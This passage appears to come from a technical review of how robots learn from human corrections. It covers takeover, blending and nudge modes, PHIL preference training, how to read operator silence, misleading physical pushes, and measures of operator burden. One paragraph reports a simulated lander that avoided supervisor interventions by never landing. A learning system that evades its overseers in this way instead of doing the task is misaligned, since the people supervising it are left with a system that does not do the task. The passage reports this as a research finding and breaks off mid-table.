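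Most people probably compensate partly. An operator who makes up half the shortfall commands (1, 3), and the robot executes (2.5, 1.5). The executed action is off by a quarter of the original error, and the input is off by half. With α at 0.5, the executed action is the better target whenever the operator makes up more than a third of the shortfall. People can see the robot move and adjust their push, which favours training on the executed blend, at least for slow movements. Training on compensated inputs is the mistake that Kelly and colleagues warned about with exaggerated steering.

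Even a complete log of one moment cannot show how much the operator compensated. An input of (0, 4) could come from someone who wants (2, 2) and has compensated, or from someone who wants (0, 4) and hasn't yet pushed harder. The operator's next input is more informative. Once the robot is moving at (2, 2), an operator who keeps the push the same is probably satisfied, and one who pushes harder is not.

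People may also compensate more or less as they learn how the robot responds. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) simulates people learning to work with robots that always execute an equal blend, and tries to infer how these people's understanding of the robot develops. BlenDAgger's inconclusive comparison of human and blended labels would also depend on how much its two operators compensated.

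### What to record

Storing only images and executed actions rules out most of these choices. The table lists the data to log in each mode and the training targets that data makes possible.

| Mode | Record at every step | Possible training targets |
|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | Executed action; who is in control | The human's action |
| Full takeover with shadow predictions | The same, plus the policy's unexecuted prediction | Also the difference between the two actions, or a preference for one over the other |
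| Added correction | Policy's command; operator's offset; executed action | The executed action or the offset |
| Blend | Operator's input; policy's command; α for each axis; executed action | The executed action, the operator's input, or an estimate of what the operator wanted |
| Directional advice | Executed action; direction and time of the advice | A shifted label or a set of acceptable actions |

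In any of these modes, tasks that involve contact also need the measured force, as Xu and colleagues' book task showed.

The executed action is worth recording along with the two commands and α, because it can differ from the action calculated from them. The robot's controller may cap the speed or smooth the motion. For example, when the robot practises alone, Singh calculates the residual from the action the robot executed after the controller applied its limits.

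For a policy that outputs chunks of actions, the log should also contain the whole predicted chunk and the time of the prediction. If the policy already planned to turn left half a second later, the operator's leftward push may have changed only the timing, which can't be determined from the current command alone.

### Keeping the policy's rejected plans

A takeover log is much more useful if the policy keeps predicting while the human is in control, because the learner then has two plans for the same situation, one from the policy and one from the human. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, describe such pairs as hard to collect, because a robot usually can't undo one action to try another. Their system therefore labels each executed action separately as desirable or undesirable. Recording the policy's predictions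 during a takeover avoids this difficulty, because the robot never has to execute them.

PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), the headset system that Jiang and colleagues introduced in November 2026, builds its training on these pairs. (They are not the group behind TRANSIC.) A correction works like this:

1. Every half second, the policy predicts the next 1.5 seconds of motion, and the headset draws the path in the real workspace. The robot executes the first third before a new prediction replaces it.
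2. The operator sees that the path will miss the cup, holds down a trigger and steers the gripper.
3. The policy keeps predicting from wherever the gripper is now. The headset displays each new path and the system stores it, but the robot doesn't follow it.
4. When the displayed path looks right, the operator lets go and the policy takes over again. The software counts that last prediction as accepted.
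5. The software treats the earlier predictions as rejected. It pairs each one with the 1.5 seconds of motion that the robot executed from the same moment.

A two-second takeover that starts at the moment of a prediction includes four predictions. The operator accepts the last, which leaves three pairs. The third pair begins one second into the takeover, and its "human" motion includes half a second in which the policy was back in control, so even here the human doesn't deserve all the credit. A takeover shorter than half a second may produce no pairs at all.

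The software also treats the policy's plan as rejected for as long as the operator holds the trigger. If the plan becomes good and the operator takes another second to notice, the software records a good plan as rejected.

Training uses the policy's ordinary imitation loss, which measures how badly the policy reproduces a given chunk. For each pair, PHIL compares the loss on the two chunks:

preference loss = −log σ(β × (loss on rejected chunk − loss on executed chunk))

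Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison affects the loss. With β at 1, the preference loss is 0.69 if the policy reproduces both chunks equally well. It falls to 0.13 if the policy's loss on the rejected chunk is 2 higher than on the preferred one, and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Only the difference matters, so the policy can lower the preference loss by getting worse at both chunks if it gets worse faster at the rejected one. PHIL adds ordinary imitation of the original demonstrations, which should limit this, but it has no separate term for imitating the human's correction.

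### What PHIL's results separate

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and closing the lid, and putting a lemon in a drawer. For each task, they trained base policies on three amounts of data, collected five correction episodes for each policy, and ran every resulting policy 25 times.

The diffusion policies averaged 30.0 percent before correction, 44.0 percent with HG-DAgger and 70.3 percent with PHIL. X-VLA, a pretrained VLA tested on all the tasks except the banana, reached 57.8 percent with HG-DAgger and 76.9 percent with PHIL.

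The group also trained a residual policy to predict the difference between the diffusion policy's shadow predictions and the executed corrections. It averaged 51.0 percent, seven points more than HG-DAgger, which learned from the same takeovers. This suggests that shadow predictions can help even without a preference loss, although the type of learner also differed. The two methods tied in six of the 12 combinations of task and data, and most of the residual policy's advantage came from three of the others.

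PHIL's larger lead combines two changes, since its operators had the headset and the operators for the other two methods did not. The group separated them using the diffusion policies with the least training data:

| Training on corrections | Preview in headset | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | – | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | No | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
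| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | Yes | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Preference loss | No | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preference loss | Yes | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | In two of five episodes | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Preference loss | In two of five episodes | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

Neither change did much alone. With imitation, the preview added three points, and without the preview, the preference loss did six points worse than imitation. Each average covers 100 runs, so both differences could easily be chance. But when operators had the preview, the preference loss beat imitation by 14 points, a gap that chance in the test runs would produce only about one time in 20.

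The two may work better together partly because an operator without the headset never saw the predictions that the software counted as rejected. The operator took over in response to the robot's visible motion, and some of the later predictions may have been fine.

The last two rows are harder to explain. Both mix two episodes from operators with the preview and three from operators without it. Imitation on this mix reached 52 percent, almost as good as PHIL, but training with the preference loss fell to 12 percent, below the base policy. The group concludes only that the value of mixing the data depends on the training method. This is a serious drawback for anyone who already has a collection of ordinary takeovers, because adding a few previewed ones could ruin the policy.

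The preview had a clearer effect on how the policies moved. An operator who steps in late has to undo the robot's mistake before continuing, and the policy can learn to make that recovery movement even when nothing is wrong. Across 120 successful runs, HG-DAgger policies trained without the preview made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, compared with 21 for those trained with it. Crediting the whole takeover to the human is therefore safer when the takeover begins before the mistake.

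### Does silence count as approval?

During most of a run, the operator gives no input. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argued in *Learning from Interventions* that this lack of input is useful feedback, because it means the robot's action was good enough, even if the human would have chosen another.

They tested the idea on a small driving robot, a tenth the size of a car. When the operator took over, the software sorted the recording like this:

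- It labelled the robot's last 15 steps before the takeover as bad, because the car planned 15 steps ahead and had probably already chosen the faulty path.
- It labelled the robot's earlier steps as good enough.
- It treated the human's steps as actions to imitate.

The learner assigns a cost to each action. Training pushes the cost of good-enough actions below a fixed threshold and the cost of bad ones above it. It also gives the human's action a lower cost than the alternatives in the same state.

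On a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger needed 223 steps of human driving before it reliably avoided collisions, and Spencer and colleagues' method needed 311. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for their method and 0.0114 for the human. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from sharp recoveries, while their method also learned from smooth driving that nobody interrupted. In simulation, their method needed less data than HG-DAgger.

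When an operator leaves a motion uncorrected, the learner can infer only that it is good enough, not that it is correct. Suppose the operator tolerates errors of up to 1 centimetre per second. Training on uncompensated blends would bring the policy to (2.5, 1.5), which is off by about 0.7 centimetres per second, and the corrections would stop. The learner could then conclude only that the wanted motion lies within 1 centimetre per second of (2.5, 1.5). A learner that copies the uncorrected motion as a demonstration treats it as exactly right. This may be one reason why training on such motion made policies worse in Ai and colleagues' fruit-picking task and on Smith and colleagues' real robot.

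The learner may also learn very little about the task from a supervisor's silence. In simulations reported in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a supervisor stopped a lunar lander only if it came down too fast near the ground. Training that penalised only interventions produced a lander that avoided intervention by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. Training that also penalised departures from the original policy, which contained some information about how to land, produced successful landings.

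In another test, the supervisor stepped in whenever the robot's action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. A robot trained to avoid interventions learned the task well when that amount was small and poorly when it was large. It also learned less well when the supervisor reacted late, because it was then penalized for the wrong actions.

### Silence when nudges are cheap

How large an error an operator tolerates depends partly on how much trouble it is to intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include this in a model of when people step in:

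probability of intervening = Φ(value of the human's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

Φ is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and c is the effort of intervening. The operator has to decide before seeing the robot's action, so the formula uses what they expect the robot to do. An operator who doesn't intervene is therefore approving only the action they expected.

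To see what c does, suppose that one in five of the robot's actions is bad, meaning that the human's would be better by 1 unit of value. The others are as good as the human's. If the operator's expectations are accurate, the formula gives these illustrative figures:

| | Free to intervene (c = 0) | Costly to intervene (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator intervenes if the action is bad | 84% | 16% |
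| Operator intervenes if the action is fine | 50% | 2% |
| Chance that the action is bad, given silence | 7% | 18% |
| Chance that the action is bad, given an intervention | 30% | 64% |

When intervening takes a lot of effort, silence hardly changes the initial 20 percent chance that an action is bad, because people let most bad actions pass. When it takes no effort, silence lowers the chance to 7 percent. Making nudges easy should therefore make silence better evidence of approval. But it also makes a nudge weaker evidence of a mistake, because people then nudge the robot even when nothing much is wrong. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that an operator who can intervene without effort may do so continually.

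This holds only if the operator is paying attention. Suppose they can intervene without effort but watch only half the time. When they don't intervene, there is still a 16 percent chance that the action is bad, almost as high as when intervening takes effort. That supports having operators hold the controls throughout, as in some of Xu and colleagues' belt runs.

In a study with ten people correcting a real robot, Korkmaz and Bıyık's model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained directly on earlier interventions. In a separate test, a policy trained with the model put a block through a matching hole 80 percent of the time after 12 corrected runs. The study did not vary the effort of intervening, and Spencer et al. and Pronovost et al. varied the intervention threshold only with simulated supervisors, so the effect of low-effort nudges on when real people choose not to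 intervene is still a prediction.

People also judge a robot's actions over several steps rather than one at a time. Teegavarapu and colleagues analysed 24 training runs in which eight people supervised a simulated robot. The robot's individual actions were about equally good whether or not someone stepped in, but before interventions it had stopped making progress, or had lost ground, over the preceding steps. A simulated supervisor based on progress ranked six learning methods in the same order as the real people did.

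Some operators deliberately wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), which had people supervise a robot exploring an area, one experienced participant reported giving the robot time to explore before intervening to address its inefficient route. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping. The timing of an intervention is still informative, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) proposes using it to help work out what the person wants. But an operator who did nothing just before intervening may have been waiting rather than approving of the robot's actions.

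Learners usually account for the operator's delay by treating a fixed period before each takeover separately. Spencer and colleagues label the 15 steps before it as bad, Xia and colleagues label ten steps as undesirable, and Ai and colleagues discard half a second. If an operator watches a stalled gripper for five seconds before helping, half a second covers only a tenth of the stall, and a learner that treats the absence of a takeover as approval would count the rest as good enough.

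## When a correction misleads the learner

A robot can learn the wrong lesson from a correction even when the log perfectly separates the operator's input from the policy's. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table, and someone pushes the arm down. The push also drags the cup sideways, towards the person. The person caused both movements but only intended the downward one.

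### Inferring goals from a push

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat a push as evidence about how the person wants the whole task done. Their robot chooses its path by adding up weighted features:

score of a path = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + ...

A feature is a number that describes the path, such as how close the cup stays to the table. The person knows how much each feature matters, and the robot has to work it out. When someone pushes the arm, the software does the following:

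1. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push. The start and end stay fixed, and points near the push move along with it.
2. It assumes that the person prefers the bent path, and calculates every feature for both paths.
3. It adjusts each weight: new weight = old weight + learning rate × (feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path).
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

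The rule in step 3 approximates Bayes' rule. It searches for weights that score the bent path well above the planned one but stay close to the robot's initial weights. Because the robot learns weights rather than a movement, one push can affect the rest of the task. If someone pushes the cup closer to one table, the robot will also carry it closer to the next.

Ten people tried this on a real arm that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or moving it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing with the learning arm than with one that gave way and then returned to its original path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 and the other arm's at 1.7, but they did not find the learning arm more predictable. Each task had only one weight to learn, so a push could not teach the arm about the wrong feature.

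### One push, two features

Now suppose the robot has two features, closeness to the table and closeness to the person. The correct weights are 0.5 and 0, both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The person pushes the cup down, which raises closeness to the table by 0.6, and accidentally raises closeness to themselves by 0.3.

Updating both weights gives 0.30 and 0.15. The robot's new path is lower, but it also brings the cup towards the person, who has to push it away again. That push has to reduce closeness to the person by 0.3 to bring the second weight back to 0.

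Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed the most. The weights become 0.30 and 0, and a second push that raises the features by 0.4 and 0.2 brings the weights to their correct values.

This rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If a push meant to raise closeness to the table raises it by 0.2 but also raises closeness to the person by 0.3, the robot learns only from the accidental change. Identifying the largest change also means little unless the features are on comparable scales.

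In simulation, the robot had a clumsy teacher who tended to pull the cup towards themselves. The teacher had to correct an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. With a teacher who pushed perfectly, the two update rules gave the same result.

Twelve people then compared the rules on a real arm. The robot had the wrong weight for height above the table in one task, and the wrong weights for both height and the cup's angle in the other. When both were wrong, one-at-a-time updates produced more accurate final weights. When only the height weight was wrong, these updates protected the cup's angle better. But the robot learned the height less well, possibly because the one-at-a-time rule ignores the downward part of any push that tilts the cup more than it lowers it.

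In both tasks, one-at-a-time updates moved the weights in the wrong direction less often, and people felt less need to undo what the robot had learned, but they did not push for less time or with less force. The researchers had told participants which rule the robot was using, so participants may have adjusted their pushes to suit it.

Most of the policies in earlier sections have no list of features to choose from, so a network that copies the corrected motion also copies the sideways drag. Random slips should partly cancel out over many corrections, but an operator's habit of pulling the arm towards their own body would not.

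### Corrections that make sense only together

A side effect can also be a temporary step that the person plans to reverse. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. If the robot interprets the first push in isolation, it learns that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

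The group's method scores the whole series of pushes under each set of weights the person might have in mind. It adds up the scores of the paths after each push, counting earlier paths less, and subtracts a penalty for effort. It then compares this total with the best total the same number of pushes could have achieved under those weights. The first push still squeezes the bag, but if nobody could have moved the bag without squeezing it a little, the method no longer treats the squeeze as evidence that the person doesn't care about squeezing it.

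Nine people each corrected the arms in five runs, and the software chose among three possible sets of weights. It chose correctly 82.2 percent of the time when it considered the sequence of pushes, 53.3 percent when it used only the final path, and 31.1 percent when it treated the pushes as independent, which is about the rate expected from guessing. In an online simulation with a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, so the advantage of using the sequence seems to depend on the person being unable to fix everything at once.

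Some pushes remain ambiguous even in sequence. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a robot should avoid a laptop with a cup beside it. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup. None of the models the researchers tested could learn from such corrections that only the laptop mattered. One did when the researchers replayed the same robot motion and moved the laptop instead. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear how easily other people would use this method.

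Adding an explanation in words is probably easier. In a manipulation task in *QuickLAP* (2025), the error in the learned weights fell from 0.102 with pushes alone to 0.044 when the person also explained the correction.

### How the robot's record changes the corrections

The same mistake may prompt different corrections depending on how the robot has behaved before. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm at any time. They believed it was learning from them, but it was following scripted paths.

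The group varied two things, with ten people in each of the six combinations:

- **Competence.** The robot was on course to succeed in either 25 or 75 percent of its attempts. Half of the planned failures ended at a hole of the wrong colour and half missed the holes.
- **Motion.** The arm took a short, efficient path ("predictable"), exaggerated its movement so that people could identify the target early ("legible"), or started towards the wrong targets ("illegible").

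The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later. With predictable and legible motion, people did the opposite:

| Motion | Robot's planned success rate | Average time of first correction | Path remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 25% | 14.3 s | 4.6% |
| Predictable | 75% | 13.5 s | 14.2% |
| Legible | 25% | 14.8 s | 4.4% |
| Legible | 75% | 13.6 s | 16.1% |

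Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Each person gave many corrections, but the statistical tests treat every correction as independent, so they overstate how certain these differences are.

The group also reports that people failed to correct 11.3 percent of the less competent robot's planned failures, compared with 2.8 percent of the more competent one's. However, these rates do not fit the study's counts. The less competent robot planned 1,440 failures and 480 successes, and the analysis includes 1,411 first corrections. If people had missed 11.3 percent of the failures and corrected the reported 2.0 percent of the successes, there would have been only about 1,290 first corrections.

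The study also reports that planned failures made up 4.1 percent of uncorrected attempts for the less competent robot and 7.1 percent for the more competent one. The counts fit much better if the paper swapped the two measures. People would then have missed about 4 percent of the less competent robot's failures and 7 percent of the more competent one's, which would reverse the published conclusion and match what the researchers expected.

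The reported rates of unnecessary corrections may have the same problem. They are 9.8 percent of planned successes for the competent robot and 2.0 percent for the other robot, but 2.0 percent is close to the share of corrected attempts that would have succeeded without correction. The timing results do not depend on any of these rates.

If people do correct competent robots earlier, the data would shift from last-second recoveries toward small adjustments as a policy improves. A learner built on a fixed tolerance for error would misinterpret one kind of correction or the other. The experiment did not test this directly, because each person saw a robot whose competence stayed the same.

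How hard operators pushed was only weakly correlated with how precise their corrections were (0.01 to 0.18 across the six groups), so a learner shouldn't treat force as a sign of accuracy.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, by members of the same team, used data from 120 people to predict when someone would correct a robot. A model using seven features of the robot's motion did better than one using only efficiency. Removing the distance to the goal generally improved the predictions, which suggests that people pay more attention to how the robot is moving than to how far it has to go. An operator may therefore correct a motion that looks wrong but would have worked.

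### Rescues that become habits

A correction that helps the robot recover in one situation can teach it behavior that is unhelpful in others, such as the unnecessary recovery movements that Jiang and colleagues counted after late takeovers.

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the human's actions in about 40,000 intervention steps with the policy's actions in the same states after it had finished learning by trial and error. The policy chose different actions, which had higher expected rewards. The group points out that operators don't know everything the policy would do, so they may correct it using a strategy that doesn't fit the rest of its behaviour.

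Takeovers can also last too long. *AutoIntervene* (2026) notes that if operators decide when to return control, a recorded correction may continue into situations the policy can already handle. Its software returns control to the policy once the robot's state and the policy's next action both resemble the demonstrations.

Recoveries can still be good training data. *RaC* (2025) found that they improved performance when operators followed two rules. First, the operator brings the robot back to a familiar situation and then corrects the part of the task that went wrong. Second, the run ends after the intervention, because later situations would depend partly on what the human had done. The policy learns to recover and try again, which is useful as long as it does so only when something has gone wrong.

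A more cautious approach assumes only that the correction was better than what it replaced. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) applied this idea to 876 corrections from the shape-placing experiments. Comparing the corrected and original motions moment by moment identified the person's goal more accurately than comparing them as a whole. No robot acted on what the model had learned, so the study does not show whether the approach prevents bad habits.

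### ARC: using corrections to guide practice

Singh's Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC, October 2026) learns from corrections without copying them. Singh gives the example of a correction that places one object sensibly but disturbs another, so the task fails. Copying this correction would repeat the failure, while a reward for completing the task would discourage the correction.

The tests used one arm of a humanoid robot to stack trays, put a marker into a narrow groove and stack cups. Each frozen base policy had learned from about 55 demonstrations. For each task, an operator watched roughly eight to ten runs and used a SpaceMouse to add corrections to the policy's motion. ARC learned from these corrections in three stages.

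To determine when to act, a gate learns to recognise the five time steps before each correction. It does not train on the correction itself because by then the operator has changed the robot's position, which won't happen when the robot runs alone. Singh also trained a gate on the moments during corrections and tested both gates on ten autonomous runs. That gate never opened, while the one trained on the earlier steps opened in all ten.

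A gate that opens during a run may still open at the wrong time. On held-out data from the marker task, the second gate detected 17 of 36 corrections before they began. TRANSIC's gate did learn from the moments of intervention and worked well on its own tasks, so training on those moments can work.

**Where to search.** The arm has seven joints, but they tend to move together in a few patterns. For example, if corrections to two joints are (2, 1), (4, 2) and (−2, −1) degrees, they all lie along one line, and a single number describes each of them. ARC finds the two or three directions that account for most of the corrections' size. Across the three tasks, these directions captured between 96.0 and 97.7 percent of the corrections' squared size.

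**What to do.** The robot practises alone. In each run, it picks one of these directions, forwards or backwards, and adds a fixed offset whenever the gate is open. A residual policy then learns from the rewards how much to move in each direction:

executed action = policy command + gate × (amount 1 × direction 1 + amount 2 × direction 2 + ...)

The gate is either 0 or 1. The robot went through two rounds of practice and training. The operator's corrections set the limits of the search, but ARC did not add them to the experience the residual policy learned from.

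The alternative was a network that copied the operator's corrections and used the same gate. Each method had 12 trials per task:

| Method | Trays | Marker | Cups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 7 | 3 | 2 | 33.3% |
| Copying the corrections | 3 | 5 | 3 | 30.6% |
| ARC | 12 | 7 | 8 | 75.0% |

The overall gain over the base policy is large, but the results for single tasks are imprecise. On the marker task, 7 successes out of 12 is consistent with a true success rate from 32 to 81 percent, and ARC's lead of two successes over copying could easily be due to chance.

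ARC also had two advantages in the comparison. It practised on the robot and received rewards, while the copying network learned only from the corrections. ARC also only had to choose among two or three directions, while the network had to predict all seven joints.

Singh trained another copying network that was limited to the same directions, but did not report its success rate. The network's adjustments were typically 3.7 times as large as ARC's in the same states. Where the adjustments were large enough to compare, they pointed the same way along the main direction only 38 percent of the time.

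This could mean that the operator's corrections were poor actions to repeat, but the second network had barely learned to predict them. Training reduced its error on new corrections only from 1.98 to 1.90 degrees, while the best possible result within those directions was 1.23. With so few corrected runs, copying may have failed because the network couldn't tell which correction to make in a given situation.

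The experiments also did not include a residual policy that practised without human corrections, so they show that ARC as a whole improved these policies, but not how much of the improvement came from the operator.

### How the correction mode matters

None of these studies compared correction modes, so their effects on these problems have to be inferred from how each mode works.

Full takeover probably makes side effects and bad habits worse. The operator has to control every part of the motion, including the parts that were fine, and the log contains the whole recovery. Because taking over requires effort, people may also wait longer before helping a robot they expect little from.

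Added corrections leave more of the motion to the policy, which limits both problems but doesn't remove them. A push on the arm can still tilt a cup, and Welte and colleagues found that an offset that helps in one place can be wrong nearby. Feeling the policy's motion through a handle may help people avoid unnecessary corrections, but they may also make more of them because nudging is easy.

Blending with a fixed weight weakens accidental movements as well as clumsy corrections. BlenDAgger's rule can have the opposite effect, because it gives the operator almost full control over a group of axes when their input is at right angles to the policy's. If someone pushing down also nudges the controller sideways, and the software registers this as a command, the nudge could replace the policy's horizontal motion.

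Directional advice is the least prone to side effects, because a key can change one axis without affecting the others. This advantage is lost when each key changes several axes at once, as in D-COACH's racing game. Advice also gives the policy no complete recovery to copy. But the operator still has to decide when the robot needs help, so their expectations of the robot can affect advice as much as they affect any other correction.

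## How operator burden is measured

Papers on correction modes often claim that their methods make the operator's work easier, but they measure that work in different ways. Suppose a robot takes 60 seconds to do a task. One operator corrects it with a single 15-second takeover, and another gives ten two-second nudges while the policy keeps running.

| Measure | One takeover | Ten nudges |
|---|---|---|
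| Interventions | 1 | 10 |
| Starts and ends of interventions | 2 | 20 |
| Time in active control | 15 s | 20 s |
| Share of the run in active control | 25% | 33% |
| Time watching or acting, if the operator stays throughout | 60 s | 60 s |

By these measures, nudging is ten times the work, a third more work or the same amount.

### What each measure leaves out

**Share of time in active control** is easy to calculate from a log, but it leaves out the effort of watching and counts a second of gentle pushing the same as a second of delicate steering. It also depends on the robot's speed. If the robot took two minutes over the same task, the takeover's share would halve, although the operator would correct just as much and wait more than twice as long.

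**The number of interventions** measures how often the operator has to act, but not for how long. Whether researchers count interventions or measure their length matters less when they follow one correction mode over time. Over Ai and colleagues' four rounds of takeovers, the share of frames under human control fell by 69.5 percent, and the number and total length of takeovers fell by similar percentages.

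**Input size** adds up how far or how hard the operator moves the controls. It isn't a fair way to compare a joystick with a force-sensing handle, and it can miss changes in skill. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues, 2019), 54 people controlled real robot arms by moving their smartphones. With practice, they finished sooner and rotated the phone more, but the measure of how far they moved it hardly changed.

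**Physical force** adds to the burden when people correct a robot by pushing it. Wang and colleagues added up the torque over the first correction and used the size of the total as the measure of effort. By this measure, pushing twice as hard for half as long takes the same effort, and a push to the left followed by an equal push to the right counts as zero because the two cancel.

**Completion time** depends on both the operator's speed and the robot's. A system can take longer and still demand less of the operator, as Assistron did when people used it to rearrange a table.

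### The cost of switching

An operator who is doing something else has to stop, reach the controls and work out what the robot is doing before they can help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, included this cost in a formula for the operator's burden:

burden = L × C + D

Operator burden is C × L + D, where C is the expected number of times control changes hands in an episode, counting both directions, L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions, and D is the expected number of actions the human performs. Ten interventions of two actions each give a burden of 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each give 4L + 20.

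LazyDAgger therefore aims for fewer, longer interventions. It calls the human when it predicts a large disagreement between human and policy, and returns control only when the actual disagreement has fallen below a lower threshold. The group compared it with an earlier method, SafeDAgger, on a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a cloth. Over ten trials, SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions, and LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 actions. The burdens are equal when

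53L + 34 = 21L + 43

which gives an L of 0.28. LazyDAgger was therefore less work whenever a switch took longer than about a quarter of an action. It also completed eight trials to SafeDAgger's two. The policies did not learn during this test, so these results are for the human and robot working together.

In the 60-second example, the formula gives 15 + 2L seconds for the takeover and 20 + 20L for the nudges. The takeover is cheaper whatever L is, as long as both kinds of switch take equally long. But an operator whose hand is already on the handle can start a nudge almost immediately, because the policy doesn't have to give up control. If s is the cost of starting or ending a nudge, the nudges cost 20 + 20s:

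| Cost of each takeover switch (L) | Takeover | Nudges, s = 0 | Nudges, s = 0.2 s | Nudges, s = L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 s | 20 s | 24 s | 20 s |
| 2.5 s | 20 s | 20 s | 24 s | 70 s |
| 5 s | 25 s | 20 s | 24 s | 120 s |

The nudges burden the operator less when L is greater than 2.5 + 10s. If switching to and from nudges takes no time, the ranking reverses at L = 2.5 seconds. If each start and end adds 0.2 seconds, it reverses at L = 4.5 seconds. Studies that compare modes therefore need to measure switching time separately for each mode.

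*A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) also weights attention switches differently. It tracks where people look while they assemble something with a robot, and gives the highest weight to switches between reading instructions and doing the assembly. These weights only rank the switches, so they can't replace L in a calculation of seconds.

### Time spent watching

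The burden formula doesn't count the time an operator spends watching the robot, because LazyDAgger's software decides when to call the operator. In many of the correction studies, operators decide for themselves when to step in, so they have to watch the whole run. In that case, both operators in the example spend the full minute watching or correcting the robot, and longer if it pauses during a switch.

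This also affects the apparent advantage of nudging. Switching takes almost no time only for an operator who is already watching with a hand on the controls, and that operator can't do other work. If software can reliably alert the operator when help is needed, an operator with an L of 5 seconds spends 25 seconds on the takeover and has the other 35 for other work.

*HELP* (2026) describes a system in which one person watches twelve robots and another performs takeovers remotely. The first person walks among the robots, resets them and signals when one needs a takeover. Together, the two people spend ten seconds of human time for each minute that a robot runs. But if every robot needed the 15-second takeover from the example each minute, the remote operator could keep up with at most four robots.

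Calling the operator also makes the robot wait. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) measures recovery time, from the alert until an exploring robot is making progress again. With real people, this time depended on both how quickly they responded and how well their help worked, so a slow recovery could come from a distracted operator or a poor correction.

### Return on human effort

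When several people look after a fleet of robots, the useful quantity is how much the fleet achieves for the human time it uses. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, defined return on human effort as the expected value of

(number of humans / number of robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and human time was measured in hundreds of time steps. If two people helped four robots for 500 steps and the fleet completed 30 tasks, the return would be 0.5 × 30 / (1 + 5), or 2.5.

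Human time here means time spent operating or resetting a robot, and excludes time spent waiting for a call. The group assumed that people always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly. The reward also includes tasks completed with human help, so the measure describes the fleet and its helpers together. The group tested the trained policies separately by running them without teleoperation and counting successes.

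A high return does not always mean that a fleet is doing well. In one simulated task, a method that had completed few tasks had a high return early on because it asked for very little help. In two other simulated tasks, a fleet of 100 robots had the highest return with ten supervisors but completed more tasks with 25 or 50.

*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of this measure, keeping only the human-time part and reporting the percentage of actions that came from a human. In its system, a program that has learned from one demonstration does most of the demonstrating and correcting, and a person steps in when failure is close. Compared with three standard takeover methods, this cut the human's share of the actions by a factor of nine to ten, while average success rates stayed within four points. Reporting success separately prevents a high ratio from hiding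 a poor result.

### NASA-TLX

None of these measures shows how demanding the work feels. For that, most robotics studies use the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10 percent of the papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used it in 2024. People rate a task on six scales:

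- **Mental demand:** how much thinking, looking and deciding it took
- **Physical demand:** how much physical activity it took
- **Temporal demand:** how rushed they felt
- **Performance:** how well they think they did, with lower scores for better performance
- **Effort:** how hard they had to work
- **Frustration:** how irritated or discouraged they felt

Each scale has 20 intervals and runs from 0 to 100. In the weighted form that NASA's manual describes, people also see all 15 pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. The raw form, often called Raw TLX, omits the comparisons and averages the six ratings.

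The two forms can disagree. Suppose one person tries both correction modes and gives these ratings:

| Scale | Weight | Takeover | Nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 70 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Temporal demand | 2 | 40 | 40 |
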